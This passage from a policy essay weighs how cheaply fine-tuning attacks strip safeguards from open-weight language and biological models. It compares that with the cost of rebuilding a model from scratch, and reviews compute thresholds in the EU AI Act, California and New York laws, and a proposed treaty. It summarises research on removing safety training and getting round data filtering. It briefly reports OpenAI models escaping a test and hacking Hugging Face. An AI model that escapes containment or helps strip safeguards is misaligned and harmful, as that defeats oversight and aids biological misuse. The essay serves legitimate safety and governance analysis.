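without changing what the model does. If M is a million, doubling the number of layers brings the factor down to a thousand, and tripling it brings the factor down to a hundred. If the defender had used a trillion instead, the attacker would need six times as many layers to reach a hundred. The defender has multiplied the factor by a million, and the attacker's model has only doubled in size.

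Experiments by Rosati and colleagues followed this pattern. When they altered every layer of a small, 360-million-parameter model, a multiplier of 100,000 forced the attacker to make the defended model about 4 times larger. A multiplier of ten million forced the attacker to make it about 10 times larger, and each training step then took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

By a rough calculation, SpecDef falls far short of making the safeguards take as much computation to remove as the model would take to rebuild. In the earlier example of a model with 8 billion parameters, pretraining took fifteen million times as much computation as fine-tuning. If the computation an attacker needs rises in proportion to the number of layers, closing that gap would take fifteen million times as many layers. If training can tolerate a factor of 10, M would have to be a number with fifteen million digits, but the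 largest number that the usual 32-bit format can hold has 39. On these assumptions, SpecDef could make removal take perhaps 40 times as much computation, turning a two-minute job on one chip into one of about an hour and a half.

In the main text, Rosati and colleagues apply their theorem to any safety method that tries to make harmful training take as long as possible, but their proof concerns defences that make the loss steeper. It assumes that the model's inputs have a limited size and that the parts of the network other than the weights can't greatly magnify a signal. Under those assumptions, a defender can increase the steepness without limit only by changing the weights, and an attacker can reverse any such change by adding layers.

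Most existing defences don't work that way. Rosati and colleagues examined the weights of several defended models, including TAR, and found stretching factors much like those of an ordinary model. These defences seem instead to make the loss unusually flat for harmful data, which leaves training little slope to follow. Rosati and colleagues therefore conclude in an appendix that the theorem does not rule them out as a class. That reading is more defensible, but it helps the defences little in practice, because the flatness can also be exploited. When Rosati and colleagues did so, most of the models that had resisted 510 training steps failed in fewer than 100.

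The theorem also does not cover data filtering, because a model trained on filtered data lacks the removed knowledge, and adding layers would not supply it. An attacker can still teach the model the missing material.

### What the numbers measure

If a defence withstands 500 steps of attack, removing it takes more than 500 steps with the methods tested, but someone with a better method may need far fewer. When Tamirisa and colleagues attacked TAR, for 500 steps by default, its average biology score was held to 35%, but Rosati and colleagues passed 60% in 66 steps. A successful attack is more conclusive than a failed one because it puts an upper limit on the number of steps needed by anyone able to repeat it.

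Zloczower and colleagues point out that the developer has to choose a defence before releasing the model, while the attacker decides afterwards how long to train. A defence that holds for a given number of training steps might fail soon after, and they concede that this could be true of VAA on Zephyr.

Steps are also a poor unit because their size varies so much. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues processed about 30,000 tokens per step, and the one on protein models about 260,000, while a step in the relearning comparison covered six short questions. Casper and colleagues note that researchers count tokens, steps, computation or effort, with no agreed standard. FLOP are the most useful unit for comparing an attack with a rebuild, because both can be measured in them. But FLOP leave out the labour of finding data and the failed attempts. Hossain and colleagues made 40 attempts for each result,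 and counting them all multiplies the computation by 40, but the total is still tiny compared with pretraining.

None of these studies measured the ability to do harm. The WMDP questions are only a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues call what they measure "biothreat proxy knowledge". A model that passes 60% of them may still be useless to someone trying to make a weapon, who needs correct answers to long chains of practical questions. The scores for harmful answers have a similar weakness, because a response can be specific and convincing but wrong. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet links the performance of protein models to biological risk. The tests therefore show that fine-tuning can reverse a safeguard's measured effect with little effort, but not how much dangerous ability the safeguard had removed or how much of it the attacker recovered.

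### Accidents and unskilled users

Developers can reply that these defences were never meant to stop an expert. Hossain and colleagues distinguish accidental tampering, in which someone adapts a model for a harmless purpose and unintentionally weakens its safeguards, from malicious tampering, in which someone sets out to remove them. Rosati and colleagues draw a similar line between safety, where there is no adversary, and security, where there is one. They present SpecDef as a contribution to safety and say it does not guarantee security.

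The evidence partly supports this reply. In TamperBench, harmless fine-tuning left the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an average harmfulness score of 0.35. CRL reduced that to 0.26, even though it did nothing against deliberate attacks. Hossain and colleagues also tried a weakened attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. Tuning a defence called Booster against it lowered the post-attack score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another. Under the full-strength attack, the harmfulness score was still at least 0.82 with every version of the two defences they tuned.

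SpecDef is not well suited to preventing accidents because it also blocks harmless fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues hope later versions could block only some kinds of training.

The case for stopping unskilled users is weaker. A defence may well stop a person who follows a tutorial and gives up when it fails, but that person can instead download a model that someone else has already fine-tuned to have no safeguards. In the 2025 talk, Casper counted some 7,000 such models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Anyone can find them by searching for "uncensored".

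## What does it cost to train an equivalent model from scratch?

The cost of training an equivalent model from scratch limits what even a perfect safeguard can achieve, and for some models that cost is already low. GPU rental prices give a rough idea of it. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October specialist cloud companies were renting out H100s for $2.74 an hour, although the median advertised price was $3.53. The table covers only the final pretraining run. It uses the lower price and assumes, as before, that an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

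| Model | Pretraining FLOP | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model, 3 billion parameters (Maiwald and colleagues) | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 4,000 | $11,000 |
| Text model, 6.9 billion parameters (O'Brien and colleagues) | 2.3 × 10²² | 16,000 | $44,000 |
| Earlier example, 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ | 500,000 | $1.4 million |

Undoing the filter on the protein model took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, which costs $33 to $55 at $2.75 per hour. A perfect safeguard would raise that cost to at most $11,000, because an attacker could train an equivalent model from scratch for that amount.

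### One ability instead of a whole model

The real limit may be lower still, because a smaller model trained on well-chosen text might be enough for someone who wants only one dangerous ability. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) gives the example of Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained partly on textbook-style text and matched or beat models with about twice as many parameters on some benchmarks. Halving the parameters halves the computation if the amount of text stays the same. But an existing model, GPT-3.5, wrote some of Phi's training text, so Phi was not built entirely from scratch.

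Nobody knows how much an attacker could save by training a more specialised model. A model that answers expert questions about biology also has to understand ordinary language and follow an argument, which it learns from general text. Specialising probably saves more for a model that only handles protein or DNA sequences.

Starting from the published weights can also save an attacker most of the cost of training, because a safeguard has to preserve the model's other abilities. Training a filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues on all the removed documents would cost roughly $3,400, a thirteenth of the $44,000 needed to train an equivalent model from scratch.

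### Three years of protection

A 2026 essay on the biological risks of open-weight models works out how strong a safeguard must be to stay useful as training gets cheaper. Its main example is Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model trained on the DNA of more than 128,000 species. Evo 2 works much like a language model, but it predicts the next nucleotide, or letter of DNA, instead of the next word. The essay puts the cost of training it at about $10 million.

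The cost of training an equivalent model falls for two reasons. Each year, chips do about 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better training methods cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to about a third. If both trends continue, the cost falls by a factor of 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 a year. The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), based on data from 2012 to 2023. In 2024, Kembery cited a similar forecast that the cost of any given ability would fall about a thousandfold in five years, which is a factor of four a year.

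If cheaper chips were the only source of savings, training Evo 2 would cost more than $100,000 for almost 14 years. At the combined rate, the cost would fall below $100,000 after 3.2 years and below $10,000 after 4.8 years. The essay's estimates of about four and six years are longer than its own rates imply.

Now suppose a developer wants to keep out anyone with a budget of $10,000 for three years. If costs fall by a factor r each year, then today's cost must be at least

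$10,000 × r³

With r at 1.4 this is about $27,000, and with r at 4.2 it is about $740,000.

The essay compares these targets with what it considers the best existing safeguard, the data filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested. It estimates that their attack, 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model, cost about $200. That looks high for the attack itself, since 17 hours on two chips would cost $93 at October's rate, but the attack didn't fully undo the filtering, so complete removal would cost more. If removal cost $200, the safeguard would have to be about 140 times stronger to meet the lower target and 3,700 times stronger to meet the higher one.

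The essay applies the 4.2 figure to the removal cost, but it fits the rebuild cost better. Cheaper chips lower both costs. However, many improvements in training methods concern a new model's design, its pretraining data, and the balance between its size and the amount of data. Someone fine-tuning published weights can't use these improvements because the developer has already made those choices. Better attacks could also lower the removal cost, perhaps suddenly, but pretraining trends don't show how fast.

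If the two costs fall at different rates, the removal cost must be at least $27,000 today and the rebuild cost at least $740,000. Developers can raise the removal cost by improving the safeguard, but the rebuild cost depends on which model they are protecting. The 6.9-billion-parameter model in the table would cost only $44,000 to rebuild today. At a factor of 4.2 a year, that would drop to about $600 in three years, and no safeguard could change that. The 8-billion-parameter example, which was trained on far more text, would still cost about $19,000 to rebuild by then.

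### Does a bigger model resist more?

The $200 figure comes from a fairly small model, and the dangerous ones may be much larger. The essay therefore assumes that the removal cost follows a power law:

C = C₀ (N/N₀)ᵏ

C is the removal cost for a model with N parameters, and C₀ is the known cost for a model with N₀ parameters, here 7 billion. The exponent k determines how quickly the cost grows with model size. A model ten times as large costs ten times as much to strip if k is 1, and a hundred times as much if k is 2.

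The next table gives the k needed to keep the removal cost above $10,000 for three years. "Chips" means that costs fall by a factor of 1.4 each year, and "both" means that they fall by a factor of 4.2.

| Removal cost at 7 billion parameters | 70 billion, chips | 70 billion, both | 700 billion, chips | 700 billion, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| $1,000 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
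| $10,000 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The computation for each token is proportional to the number of parameters, so k is 1 if large and small models need the same number of tokens to relearn the blocked subject, which is a natural first guess. It is higher only if large models need more tokens. They probably need fewer, according to the essay, because they tend to learn more from each example and might work out the missing knowledge from related subjects. If so, k is below 1, and even a 700-billion-parameter model would not meet the lower target, starting from $200.

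Developers have learned to increase the training data in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large takes about a hundred times as much computation to pretrain. If k is 1, stripping it takes only ten times as much. Small models therefore take little computation to rebuild. Larger models take far more, and stripping them takes a smaller fraction of that amount.

The essay found no published measurement of k for any safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues have since undone filtering in protein models of several sizes, but their largest had 3 billion parameters, so applying the trend to a 70-billion-parameter model would mean extrapolating more than twentyfold. Glarou and Jaggi's results, also from small models, suggest that k depends on the method, because the removal cost grew faster with model size under suppression than under filtering.

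C₀ is uncertain too. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, from Princeton's centre for technology policy, reports that researchers undid the filtering on a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 in less than an hour on one H100, which costs under $3 at October's price.

### Newer estimates

The rate of hardware improvement has changed only slightly. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that chip performance per dollar has improved by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Almost all of that improvement came after mid-2024, when performance per dollar roughly doubled as buyers switched to NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips. People who rent their chips may not have seen any saving. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (April 2026) reports that H100 rental prices had risen 40%.

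Estimates for training methods have gone up much more. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models. They related that score to computation by

capability = s × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here s is how much a model gains from extra computation, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/s). With s at 0.168 and Δb at 0.297, the factor is about 6. But this value of s comes from only three families of Llama models, and the factor ranged from 1 to 50 across them.

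Two months later, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho made a best guess of tenfold a year once the later stages of training are included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Ho also takes seriously an objection to the earlier threefold estimate, which assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth up to nine times too fast.

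The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. For each level of ability, Scher looked at the models that had reached it with the least computation so far. The computation needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on how Scher averaged the results. Scher expected a factor of about 20 the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

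Scher's measure is the closest to what matters here, because someone rebuilding a published model is catching up with an ability that already exists. But it is very noisy, because only a handful of models determine the trend at each level. Epoch AI notes that the method sometimes gives absurd results, such as progress of 30,000-fold a year. Developers can also train for the benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

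An attacker might not get all of these gains. Epoch AI thinks most of the progress may come from better data, on which the leading companies spend billions of dollars. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that companies can keep data and methods secret, which could slow progress considerably for everyone else. Small developers would still catch up in the long run, as long as at least some progress reached them.

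The two trends affect compute monitoring differently, because cheaper chips lower the price of a training run without changing its size in FLOP, while better methods reduce the FLOP needed. If methods improved threefold each year, a run of 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP would need only 2.7 × 10²² after three years. With sixfold yearly improvement, it would need 3.3 × 10²¹. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that to catch training to a given level of ability, monitoring has to cover more and more computing capacity over time, or a lot from the beginning.

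### Do small runs benefit as much?

All these estimates assume that progress is equally fast for training runs of every size, which may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes training twice as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a thousand times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for this effect by removing improvements from a small language model and measuring how much more computation it then needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated from other papers that untested improvements added less than another tenfold. The total for small runs is therefore less than a hundredfold, whereas the usual estimate for 2012 to 2023 is 22,000-fold. A hundredfold gain over eleven years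 is about 1.5 times a year.

They attribute most of the difference to two changes that help large runs more than small ones. One was the move from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, which today's language models use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of data. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

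This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters and no run used more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP. The cheapest rebuild in the first table takes over 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI extends the results to 10²³ FLOP, which is closer to the size of a serious rebuild, and gets an improvement of a factor of 2.23 per year. That extrapolation spans five orders of magnitude and leaves out most of the gains from better data. Ho and colleagues also thought that progress might be faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they had too little data to check.

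If large runs do benefit more from each improvement, the rebuild cost should fall more slowly over time, because each improvement shrinks the run needed for a given ability, and a smaller run gains less from the next one. But limits on computation might change what researchers work on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that under a long-term limit, developers might find methods that use small runs increasingly well, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A strict limit on large runs could then encourage research that makes rebuilding harder to notice.

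The last table compares the rates. All but the essay's two combine an estimate for training methods with the newer hardware figure of 1.49. The third column shows how much a model would have to cost to rebuild today for that cost to stay above $10,000 for three years.

| Yearly fall in cost | Evo 2 after three years | Rebuild cost needed today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (essay, chips only) | $3.6 million | $27,000 |
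| 3.3 (Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated) | $270,000 | $370,000 |
| 4.2 (essay, both) | $135,000 | $740,000 |
| 8.9 (Ho and colleagues) | $14,000 | $7.1 million |
| 14.9 (Epoch AI) | $3,000 | $33 million |
| 29.8 (MIRI) | $380 | $265 million |

Even with a perfect safeguard, Evo 2 only just passes the three-year test at the rate from Ho and colleagues, and it fails at the two highest rates. These rates come from language models, though, and a DNA model may not improve as quickly. Much of the progress in language models seems to come from choosing or writing better text, and developers can't improve a genome in the same way.

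### Data, skill and failed attempts

The price of the final training run excludes a good deal of other work, including the large job of preparing trillions of tokens of data. But the data may be easier to get for training from scratch than for fine-tuning. An attacker who fine-tunes a filtered model has to find the material that the developer removed, while someone who pretrains on a public collection of web pages can leave it in without knowing which documents are dangerous.

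Failed attempts can cost more than the successful run. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many new ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", and testing them takes large experiments. A team that copies a published method avoids much of this expense. Even if failures multiplied the bill by ten, the extra cost would delay the attacker by only about 19 months at a rate of 4.2 times a year.

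Skill may be a bigger obstacle than money for many people, but AI agents are taking over more of the engineering. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* provides one sign of this from OpenAI's Codex project, which makes a coding agent. In the year to mid-2026, the share of working days on which contributors added code that would normally take a great deal of effort rose from about 2% to about 8%. This is ordinary software work, and pretraining a large model is harder.

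GovAI, an AI policy research institute, reports in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that agents already help with removing safeguards. In the report's main example, as described by the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (2026), an AI engineer with no experience in biology used a coding agent to get round the data filtering on a biological model in one weekend, for about the price of a games console. Because the engineer already knew how to train models, the case is better evidence that the work doesn't require a biologist than that it doesn't require an engineer.

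Computation is also only part of the cost of a biological attack. According to the essay, another $10,000 may not deter anyone who can pay for the laboratory work, and the other expenses may exclude people with small budgets anyway. The essay's three-year target therefore matters mainly for attackers who could afford everything except the model. Safeguards could delay these attackers, it argues, while governments and scientists prepare other defences.

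## Which training runs do laws and proposed agreements cover?

A rule about training runs can help close the loophole only if it covers runs as small as a rebuild. The pretraining runs in the first cost table used between 5.7 × 10²¹ and 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP, about 140 times the largest of those runs. At the same rental price for H100s, a run at that threshold costs about $190 million. The European Union has thresholds at 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP. A proposed international agreement would start at 10²² FLOP, and a run of that size costs about $19,000.

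### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the European market, to document the model, summarise its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that were trained with this much computation and another 126 that might have been.

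Much heavier duties begin at 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk". This means roughly that the model is among the most capable and could do harm on a large scale. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a run will cross it. It must also test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the weights against theft. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as the number of parameters or the size of the data set. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

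Someone who fine-tunes another developer's model rarely takes on any of these duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that person becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find or estimate the original compute, the threshold is instead one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model, according to the law firm Freshfields. A modifier who exceeds the threshold has duties only for the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the Commission's guidelines.

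None of the attacks described earlier uses close to one-third of the original model's training compute. For the example model with 8 billion parameters, that threshold would be 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, five million times what the two-minute fine-tuning used. Even training O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model on all the documents removed from its training data would take only a thirteenth of its original compute. The Commission set the threshold high so that businesses could adapt models without becoming regulated developers.

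The Act also barely covers secret rebuilds. Its duties mostly apply to models put on the market, and a person who trains a model for a private attack does not need to put it on the market.

### The United States

The figure of 10²⁶ comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Under the order, a company had to tell the federal government if it was training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also had to share the results of its safety tests and explain how it protected the weights. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³ operations. The lower threshold would have covered the DNA model Evo 2, which took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but not the largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained, which took a seventeenth of the threshold.

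The order had a separate threshold for hardware. Anyone who acquired or owned a cluster in one data centre, with fast connections between the machines, had to report its location and capacity if it could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100s at their rated speed.

California adopted the general threshold but not the biological one. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025 and applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Brookings, a think tank, expects it to cover only a handful of companies. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* includes among these risks expert-level help with a biological weapon and harm to 50 or more people. The developer must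 also report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Developers with less revenue have lighter duties, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The maximum penalty is $1 million. None of these duties requires a company to tell the state about a training run before starting it.

SB 53 counts later fine-tuning toward a model's total computation, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computation to cross the threshold. A person who downloads a large model and fine-tunes it briefly therefore doesn't seem to become a frontier developer.

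New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, now has almost the same scope as California's law. The original version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, it also covered smaller models distilled from these if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The final version follows California's definition instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the heavier duties now depend on a developer's revenue.

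When an incident involves a model that outsiders have modified, New York's RAISE Act places the duty to report on the original developer, not on whoever made the changes. The report may describe the limits of what the developer knows, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

An earlier California bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, would have gone further by covering large modifications to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as well as the models themselves. It would have applied to a fine-tuned version if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and passed a separate compute threshold, initially 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Every attack described so far used less than a millionth of that compute, so the bill would have missed them all. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it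 in 2024, partly because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A year later, he signed SB 53, which has the same general threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

The bills of late 2026 keep a compute threshold but lower it tenfold. Anthropic drafted a federal bill that would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On December 7, California legislators introduced AB 1, which would lower SB 53's threshold to the same figure. AB 1 would also place independent evaluators inside the companies, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026). A second bill, SB 27, would limit the share of its computing power that a company could use for AI research.

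Part of the pressure for stricter rules came from an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but then asked California to strengthen it. Most of the changes that these bills propose also involve the leading companies.

### A ban above 10²⁴ FLOP

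The lowest thresholds come from a draft treaty by a team at MIRI, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until researchers know how to do it safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each member government would have to enforce the limits on everyone within its jurisdiction.

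The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require advance approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allow runs below 10²² without permission. For a run that needs approval, the government would have to give the treaty's technical body access to the training code and data, along with an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only training methods from an approved list.

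Published models have a stricter limit. For any model that already existed when the agreement took effect, it would ban further training that used more than 10²³ FLOP and require approval for further training that used between 10²² and 10²³. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many were open-weight. They accept that governments can't stop people from using these models but think governments could prevent large modifications.

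However, removing a safeguard does not take a large modification. The lower limit of 10²² is about 770 times the compute that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models, and about 200,000 times the compute used in the two-minute example.

The agreement also sets a hardware threshold far below the one in Executive Order 14110. Governments would have 120 days to register every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility that inspectors could visit. The definition of a cluster also limits the chips' total memory. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own enough to be affected.

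The hardware and training thresholds are meant to work together. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s using fast, low-precision arithmetic would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At the slower rate assumed earlier, the times would be 18 days and five years.

An attacker with an unregistered cluster of the largest permitted size would therefore need 1.5 to 3.5 years to pretrain the 8-billion-parameter example, which makes the hardware limit a serious obstacle. Pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter model from O'Brien and colleagues would take only 17 to 42 days on the same cluster, so the limit would be a mild inconvenience.

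Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They would put the ban at 10²⁴, slightly below what the best models of August 2025 had used, to leave a margin for better training methods. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, took about 3 × 10²⁴. They would start monitoring at 10²² because hobbyists would be unlikely to cross it by accident and models of that size had so far seemed harmless. Biological models of that size may not be harmless, because they can be useful in a narrow field even when much smaller.

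### Which rebuilds would count?

The table below applies the rules to five models that someone might want to rebuild. The figure for gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, comes from Scher and colleagues. "Basic duties" are the EU's documentation requirements, which apply if the developer puts the model on the market.

| Model to rebuild | FLOP | SB 53 and RAISE | EU AI Act | Order 14110 (revoked) | MIRI agreement |
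|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model, 3 billion parameters | 5.7 × 10²¹ | None | None | None | None |
| Text model, 6.9 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² | None | None | None | Approval |
| Text model, 8 billion parameters | 7.2 × 10²³ | None | Basic duties | None | Approval |
| Evo 2 | 2 × 10²⁴ | None | None | Report | Ban |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 × 10²⁴ | None | Basic duties | None | Ban |

The two state laws cover none of these runs. Rebuilding gpt-oss-120b would cost about $9.5 million at October's price for H100s. AB 1 wouldn't cover that run either, because it is half the size of the proposed threshold. The EU's rules don't cover Evo 2 because it produces DNA sequences rather than text, speech, images or video, so it doesn't meet the usual test for a general-purpose model.

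California's legislators knew that *California SB 53* (2025) left a gap. They wrote in it that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require another law. A rebuild of an older open-weight model is one example.

The MIRI agreement covers four of the five, although its technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine. It is this broad because its purpose is to stop AI from becoming more capable, which means regulating ordinary research and business as well as suspected attackers. A government that only wanted to close the from-scratch loophole might accept the reporting requirement but would have little reason to ban runs above 10²⁴.

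### Reporting a run and finding one

A reporting threshold determines when a developer has to report a training run. Whether an authority can find a developer who doesn't report depends on the detection limit, the smallest undeclared run that inspectors would probably find. The detection limit can be much higher than the reporting threshold, because a legislature can lower the threshold by changing one number, while lowering the detection limit takes inspectors, records and equipment.

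CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on developers. This approach suits large companies, which have public products and reputations and assets to protect. It would do little to stop someone who wanted a model for a biological attack, because a person willing to commit that crime is unlikely to be deterred by a fine of up to $1 million for failing to file a report.

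A rule is more useful if it also places a duty on someone who has no reason to hide the training run. SB 1047 would have made companies that rent out large clusters check who their customers were, and Executive Order 14110 required cluster owners to report their clusters. An attacker who rents chips may lie about what they are for, but the company renting them out still knows how many it has supplied and for how long. But both rules applied only to very large amounts of computation. A thousand H100s could pretrain the 8-billion-parameter model in three weeks, and the order's threshold for reporting a cluster was a hundred times the capacity of those chips.

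Of these rules, only the MIRI agreement sets out how to look for hidden chips, using sales records, inspections, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international agreements, including this one, and divides enforcement into three tasks. Inspectors have to stop monitored chips from being used to break the rules, keep new chips from going to unmonitored sites, and find chips that are already hidden.

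Koopmanschap and Barten found that the proposals paid most attention to the first task. They expect the third task to fail first as thresholds fall, because a small facility looks much like any other building and there are far more buildings to check. Scher and colleagues have a similar worry about their own agreement, which would require governments to register clusters of 17 chips. They think clusters of 10,000 chips would be fairly easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. For clusters as small as 17, the agreement would depend heavily on owners being willing to comply.

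### Is computation the right thing to measure?

Developers can apply a compute threshold before training a model, which is its main advantage. They know roughly how many parameters and tokens they plan to use, and can estimate the total compute from these with the rule of thumb. Scher and colleagues would rather limit dangerous abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. By the time tests reveal a dangerous ability, the weights exist and someone may already have copied them.

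A threshold also spares most developers from expensive tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes it as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer attention. On this view, a model above the threshold isn't necessarily dangerous. The filter works well if the most dangerous models are also the largest, but it works badly against the loophole because the model an attacker needs may be years behind the frontier.

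David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks that even a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover too many companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put the leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and said that smaller developers would bear costs that large laboratories could more easily afford. Sacks has a point, because a fixed threshold would gradually cover more companies. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $19 million at October's price, which is out of reach for most start-ups, but if chips continue to improve by a factor of 1.49 a year, the same run will cost about $2.6 million in five years.

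The opposite objection is that better training methods eventually make any fixed threshold too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that some of these models set new performance records. Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in training methods and argued that computation had become an inadequate guide to what a model can do.

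SB 53 counts the computation used for reinforcement learning and other later training, and so does Kaplan's figure, according to a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). Most of the year's Claude models therefore appear to fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. If they do, the law doesn't require Anthropic to publish a transparency report when it releases one, even if the model is among the best in the world.

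SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic, because a company needs only one model above the threshold to count as a frontier developer. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's largest models could have used more than 10²⁶ operations without contradicting Kaplan's statement, and he considered 3 × 10²⁶ plausible for one of them. But a company that kept all its models below the threshold would have no duties under SB 53, however capable those models were. The law directs California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definition each year, starting by January 2027, and Kaplan's disclosure gives the department a strong reason to do so.

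The disclosure also weakens part of Sacks's argument. If many of the best models are trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold of 10²⁵ is less than a factor of ten below them, rather than a factor of a hundred. BackslashN concluded, more worryingly, that unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to train dangerous models, or might be already. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the most dangerous abilities require. Anthropic's methods are also secret, so an attacker could not immediately match its efficiency.

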